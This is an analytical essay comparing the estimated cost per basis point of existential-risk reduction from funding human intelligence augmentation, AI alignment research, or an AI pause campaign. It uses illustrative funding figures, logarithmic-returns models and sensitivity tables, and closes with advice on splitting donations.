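Donors expect to give hundreds of times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the only known grant round for augmentation offers. That gap could make an extra dollar for augmentation unusually valuable, or it could mean that donors have found little there worth funding. Estimating the cost of removing one basis point of existential risk shows which assumptions favour augmentation, alignment research or a pause.

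### Money and people in each field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training new people), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

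Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The 2026 total overstates spending on alignment research, because it includes policy work and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hadn't published a list of these grants and plans to spend some of it on biological and cyber threats.

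Spending by companies and governments is much less clear. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, guesses that AI companies spent $400–700 million on safety in 2025 and governments $100–200 million. The company figure includes some training that also makes ordinary products more useful. No better total seems to exist. A reasonable round figure for alignment research funding from all sources is $2 billion a year, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

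*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 people doing technical work at AI safety organisations in September 2025, and another 500 in areas such as policy. A commenter objected that this leaves out safety researchers who work elsewhere, especially in universities. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the whole field at around 2,000 people.

Nobody appears to have added up the funding for pause advocacy. The 2025 count found 35 people at the best-known groups, with 20 at PauseAI, 10 at ControlAI and 5 doing advocacy at MIRI. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that the group spends about £100,000 a year. Groups that campaign for AI regulation more broadly have much more money. Public First Action, one of the largest, says it has raised $80 million, but it doesn't campaign for a pause (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has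 raised $80 million*, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the two biggest AI political committees had together raised more than $200 million, so a small pause campaign may struggle to get politicians' attention.

There is no public estimate of total spending on augmentation or of how many people work on it. The only public figure is the $2–4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026. As of 1 November, the fund hadn't announced who would receive the money. A new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, may also fund augmentation projects. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen are among its 15 evaluators.

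### How returns fall as a field grows

Donors tend to fund a field's best projects first, so later money usually achieves less. A common assumption is that each doubling of a field's spending achieves as much as the previous one, even though it costs twice as much. Economists call such returns logarithmic. If doubling spending from *S* lowers risk by *d*, the next dollar lowers it by:

*d* ÷ (*S* × ln 2)

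Suppose a field will spend $10 billion over five years (*S*), and doubling that would remove 50 basis points of risk (*d*). With logarithmic returns, the next $1 million would remove about 50 / (0.69 × 10,000) ≈ 0.007 basis points, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 10,000 is *S* in millions of dollars. In a field with a tenth of the money and the same *d*, it would remove ten times as much. *S* has to cover the whole period because a donor who adds a dollar a year for five years gives five dollars.

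The formula exaggerates the value of money in very small fields. As *S* approaches zero, it makes the next dollar almost infinitely valuable, although a biologist can't do anything useful with one dollar. Some projects achieve nothing until they have a certain amount of funding. If a monkey experiment costs $4 million, $3 million may buy only an unfinished experiment.

A donor can estimate the value of a smaller gift to such a project. Suppose other donors will give it between $2 million and $6 million, with every amount equally likely. A gift of $1 million has a one-in-four chance of completing the funding, so on average it provides a quarter of the experiment's value for a quarter of the price. If the others are certain to give less than $3 million, the same gift buys nothing. Donors can guard against this by offering money only if others give enough. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival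 and Flourishing Fund, offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if others gave another $10 million.

Extra money also does little if a field can't find enough suitable people. The number of technical AI safety staff grew by about 21% a year up to 2025, while Coefficient Giving's commitments are nearly tripling in 2026. Some of the money can go on computing and higher salaries, but Coefficient Giving says its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of its staff, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, much of the money would usually stay unspent for another year.

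A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The staff member replied that a good group can lack money for several reasons. It may want other funders to avoid depending on one, its extra projects may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or nobody there may have had time to look at its latest plans. The reason matters to smaller donors because a gift that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have made may only leave more money in its account, whereas a gift to a group it hasn't had time to examine pays for work that wouldn't happen otherwise.

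Augmentation may lack grantmakers too. A commenter who claimed to be qualified to assess augmentation grants asked people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying for a job there, and hadn't heard back.

### The cost of faster augmentation

Suppose $500 million would make a method of strong augmentation available in 5 years instead of 10. That sum is within the earlier estimate of $200 million to $1 billion for the whole technical stage. The other inputs are also illustrative:

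- The technology has a 0.5 chance of working.
- If it works, its users have a 0.3 chance of finding an exit, given enough time.
- AGI has a 0.5 chance of being ruinous if they don't find one before it arrives.

The product of these chances is 0.075. As in the earlier correction for AGI going well, the hazard here is the yearly chance that AGI arrives. At a 5% hazard, the model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives a gain of 236 basis points, which falls to 17.7 when multiplied by 0.075. Spending $500 million for that gain costs about $28 million per basis point.

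| Yearly hazard | Risk removed by $500 million | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 basis points | $17 million |
| 5% | 18 basis points | $28 million |
| 10% | 3.3 basis points | $150 million |
| 13% | 1 basis point | $500 million |
| 20% | 0.05 basis points | $10 billion |
| 20% for ten years, then 2% | 3.8 basis points | $130 million |

Funders often have a bar, meaning the lowest cost-effectiveness they will accept in a grant. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum lists several bars for work on existential risk. The median is a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $460 million per basis point. The illustrative programme beats that bar if the hazard stays below about 13% a year, or if it is 20% for only the first ten years.

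This collection of bars is probably out of date, but there seems to be no newer one. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, the least cost-effective grants now cost $2.7 billion per basis point, about six times as much as before. Using this bar raises the break-even hazard only from 13% to 17%, because the value of faster augmentation falls steeply as the hazard rises. AI has also become more dangerous since 2024, which could have made good safety grants more valuable and partly offset the fall in returns.

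The five-year speed-up matters at least as much as the price. If $500 million brought the method forward by only one year, each basis point would cost about $160 million at a 5% hazard. If it brought the method forward from year 23 to year 18, which is closer to the slow schedule for reprogenetics, each basis point would cost $55 million.

For the earlier donor who sees an 80% chance that the hazard is 20% and a 20% chance that it is 2%, the programme removes an average of 5.9 basis points of risk, at about $85 million per basis point. Averaging the costs per basis point under the two hazards would wrongly give more than $8 billion.

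### The cost of alignment research

At $2 billion a year, alignment research would cost $10 billion over five years. Few people have estimated how much risk doubling that sum would remove. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives two guesses for the effect of the whole field. The low guess is a 1% chance of cutting risk by 1% after 20 years, an expected reduction of 1 basis point. The middle guess is a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% after five years, an expected reduction of 250 basis points.

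Past growth in spending can be used to turn the middle guess into a rough value for one doubling. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes Toby Ord's estimate that $10–50 million was spent on AI risk in 2020. Going from the middle of that range to $2 billion takes about six doublings. If each contributed equally to the 250 basis points, the next one would remove about 40 basis points.

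| Risk removed by doubling $10 billion | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 1 basis point | $6.9 billion |
| 50 basis points | $140 million |
| 300 basis points | $23 million |

The top row is close to Benson-Tilsen's view that extra resources hardly help alignment, and the bottom row is close to Greenblatt's view that risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Alignment research beats the $460 million bar if a doubling reduces risk by more than 15 basis points.

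The cost per basis point will probably rise as more donors arrive. According to the May 2026 post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. If alignment research received $30 billion over five years instead of $10 billion, the middle estimate would rise to about $420 million per basis point. A donor who expects this should probably give soon. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

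### The cost of a pause

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that their group, ControlAI, would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress and six to approach state legislators. It would also fund campaigns in every other G7 country to match ControlAI's current British one, and buy around two billion views of its advertisements.

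A single ControlAI employee in Canada with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. ControlAI also reports that about half the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. This is good evidence that more staff would produce more meetings and supporters, but much weaker evidence that they would make a ban more likely.

Readers challenged the plan's odds in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a LessWrong discussion. One pointed to a footnote in which Miotti and colleagues attribute their probabilities mostly to gut feeling, and asked why $500 million a year should give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.003%. One of the three who wrote the plan replied that they had estimated the odds of passing each major barrier, then gone back to a gut estimate because listing more barriers tends to lower the final probability however likely the outcome really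 is.

ControlAI's two estimates also suggest that a very small campaign might achieve little. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in budget adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, which falls to zero at about $16 million a year. This extends two rough guesses well beyond the budgets they describe, but it is a reason not to assume that a $1 million campaign would have a fiftieth of the effect of a $50 million one.

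The next table covers a five-year, $250 million campaign. It uses the earlier illustrative figure of 100 basis points for each year AGI is delayed. The last column uses ControlAI's odds and assumes they measure how much the campaign would raise the chance of a ban. This assumption is generous, since governments might agree to a ban without the campaign.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | ControlAI's odds |
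|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of an agreement | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
| Delay if it happens | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Risk removed on average | 0.2 basis points | 5 basis points | 100 basis points |
| Cost per basis point | $1.3 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million |

### Inputs that change the ranking

With the middle estimates and a 5% hazard, augmentation is cheapest, followed by a pause and then alignment research. The table shows how the cost per basis point changes when one or two inputs change. The last three rows assume that the money also brings AGI closer, adding 100 basis points of risk for each year lost.

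| Change | Augmentation | Pause | Alignment | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28 million | $50 million | $140 million | Augmentation |
| The hazard is 10% | $150 million | $50 million | $140 million | Pause |
| $500 million speeds up augmentation by only one year | $160 million | $50 million | $140 million | Pause |
| Augmented people have a 5% chance of finding an exit | $170 million | $50 million | $140 million | Pause |
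| The campaign raises the chance of an agreement by 10 points | $28 million | $5 million | $140 million | Pause |
| A doubling of alignment spending removes 300 basis points | $28 million | $50 million | $23 million | Alignment |
| The hazard is 10%, and the campaign raises the chance of an agreement by 0.1 points | $150 million | $500 million | $140 million | Alignment |
| Faster augmentation brings AGI three months closer | Raises risk | $50 million | $140 million | Pause |
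| The pause campaign brings AGI one month closer | $28 million | Raises risk | $140 million | Augmentation |
| Doubling alignment spending brings AGI one year closer | $28 million | $50 million | Raises risk | Augmentation |

Augmentation falls behind a pause at a hazard of about 7% and behind alignment research at about 10%. Many people in this debate put the hazard for the next few years above both figures. The table holds the costs of a pause and of alignment research constant when the hazard changes, which isn't quite right, because if AGI came very soon, a campaign would have less time to win over governments and new alignment researchers would have less time to train.

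Even small harmful effects can outweigh the benefits. At a 5% hazard, faster augmentation does more harm than good if it brings AGI forward by more than 65 days. Companies might speed up by that much if somebody announced a working method. For the $250 million campaign, the limit is 18 days. A critic of ControlAI's plan feared that it would speed up AGI, arguing that earlier warnings about AI had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another reader thought the damage would be small because many powerful people already know about AI. For an extra $1 billion of alignment research, the limit is about 25 days. People in the field seem to agree that some alignment research does harm, but they disagree about which research does.

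### How far to trust the numbers

A single wrong input can ruin an estimate of this kind. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) gave a group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, but their actual figure was 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem suspects the mistake came from using an AI model to find sources without checking the result, and warns that other numbers in the piece may be wrong too.

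Multiplying even careful guesses leaves a donor with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an estimate has four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 9. If a single mistaken belief makes all four too high or too low, the factor is 81. For instance, someone who overestimates how much intelligence matters may overestimate both the chance that augmented people find an exit and the number of parents willing to use the technology.

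A donor who picks the option with the lowest estimated cost should also expect it to cost more than estimated, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be too low. This is a particular risk for augmentation, because there are hardly any past results with which to correct its estimate.

The middle estimates for alignment and a pause are not quite consistent either. In the time-and-experts model, doubling the time before AGI improves alignment as much as doubling the number of researchers twice. Suppose AGI is five years away, and each doubling of alignment funding doubles the number of researchers and removes 50 basis points of risk. A five-year delay would double the time available, so it should remove about 100 basis points, not the 500 in the pause estimate. With that correction, a pause costs $250 million per basis point, more than alignment research.

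A donor who still believes that a five-year delay removes 500 basis points has to assume that doubling alignment funding removes 250. Alignment research then costs about $28 million per basis point, the same as augmentation. Under either assumption, the $250 million campaign is a better use of money than alignment research only if it raises the chance of a five-year delay by more than 1.8 percentage points. Both reduce risk by increasing alignment progress, so a donor can choose between them without knowing how hard alignment is. The threshold would be lower if governments also used the delay to prepare in other ways.

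Adding up separate estimates can count the same benefit twice. Suppose the hazard is 10%, a pause would cut it to 2%, and the other augmentation inputs stay the same. Through the augmentation plan alone, the effects would be:

| | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| Faster augmentation without a pause | 3 basis points |
| A pause without faster augmentation | 271 basis points |
| Both | 300 basis points |

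If the augmentation funder assumes that the pause will happen, they will credit their grant with 29 basis points. If the pause funder assumes that augmentation will speed up, they will credit theirs with 297. The total is 326, which is 26 more than the two projects achieve together. Each funder should instead average over the cases in which the other project succeeds and fails. Alignment research, by contrast, can make augmentation less valuable. If it succeeds in time, augmentation is no longer needed to prevent AGI ruin, so adding the two benefits would overstate the total.

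### When to split a donation

A donor with $1 million should normally give it all to the use that seems to remove the most risk per dollar. A gift of this size hardly changes any of the costs above, so splitting it would move money from the best option to a worse one. This holds even when the donor is unsure which option is best, because the estimates already allow for uncertainty. Splitting the gift lowers the chance that all of it achieves nothing, but that is a different goal from reducing existential risk as much as possible.

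A small donor can't fund a $500 million programme but might be able to fund its first test. Suppose a $2 million experiment has a 10% chance of revealing a route that makes augmentation available two years sooner. At a 5% hazard and with the other inputs unchanged, the experiment would remove about 0.65 basis points of risk, at a cost of roughly $3 million per basis point. This is much cheaper than the programme's average, but only if somebody else pays for everything that follows a successful test.

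Small gifts can also make a large difference to small campaigns. With an extra €200,000, PauseAI would hire a social media director, a video creator and a web designer, and spend more on advertising and small grants. Its British group, whose funding ran only to the middle of 2026, could operate for a year on £100,000. How much this reduces risk depends on whether small campaigns help to build a larger one or achieve little below a certain size.

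A large donor has to consider splitting their money between causes because each gift makes the next one to the same cause less valuable. Suppose pause advocacy will receive $100 million over five years anyway, its returns are logarithmic, and another $250 million would remove 5 basis points of existential risk. The first extra dollars would then cost $25 million per basis point and the last about $88 million. After about $450 million, further money for a pause would remove no more risk per dollar than alignment research would, and the donor should start dividing it between the two.

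The table gives the results for a donor with $1 billion, assuming that the hazard is 5%, that augmentation achieves nothing with less than $500 million, and that the projects don't affect each other.

| Use of $1 billion | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| All to alignment research | 7 basis points |
| A third to each | 8 basis points |
| All to a pause | 10 basis points |
| Half to augmentation and half to a pause | 25 basis points |

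Equal shares do badly because a third of the money is too little for the augmentation programme. At a 10% hazard, the last option reduces risk by only about 10 basis points, hardly more than giving everything to a pause. The donor would then have little reason to accept the controversy that comes with augmentation.

Many small donors together have the same effect as one large donor. Like the hundred donors in the earlier example, they can divide their money badly if nobody checks what the others have given. Checking is hard for augmentation and a pause because nobody has published total funding for either field.
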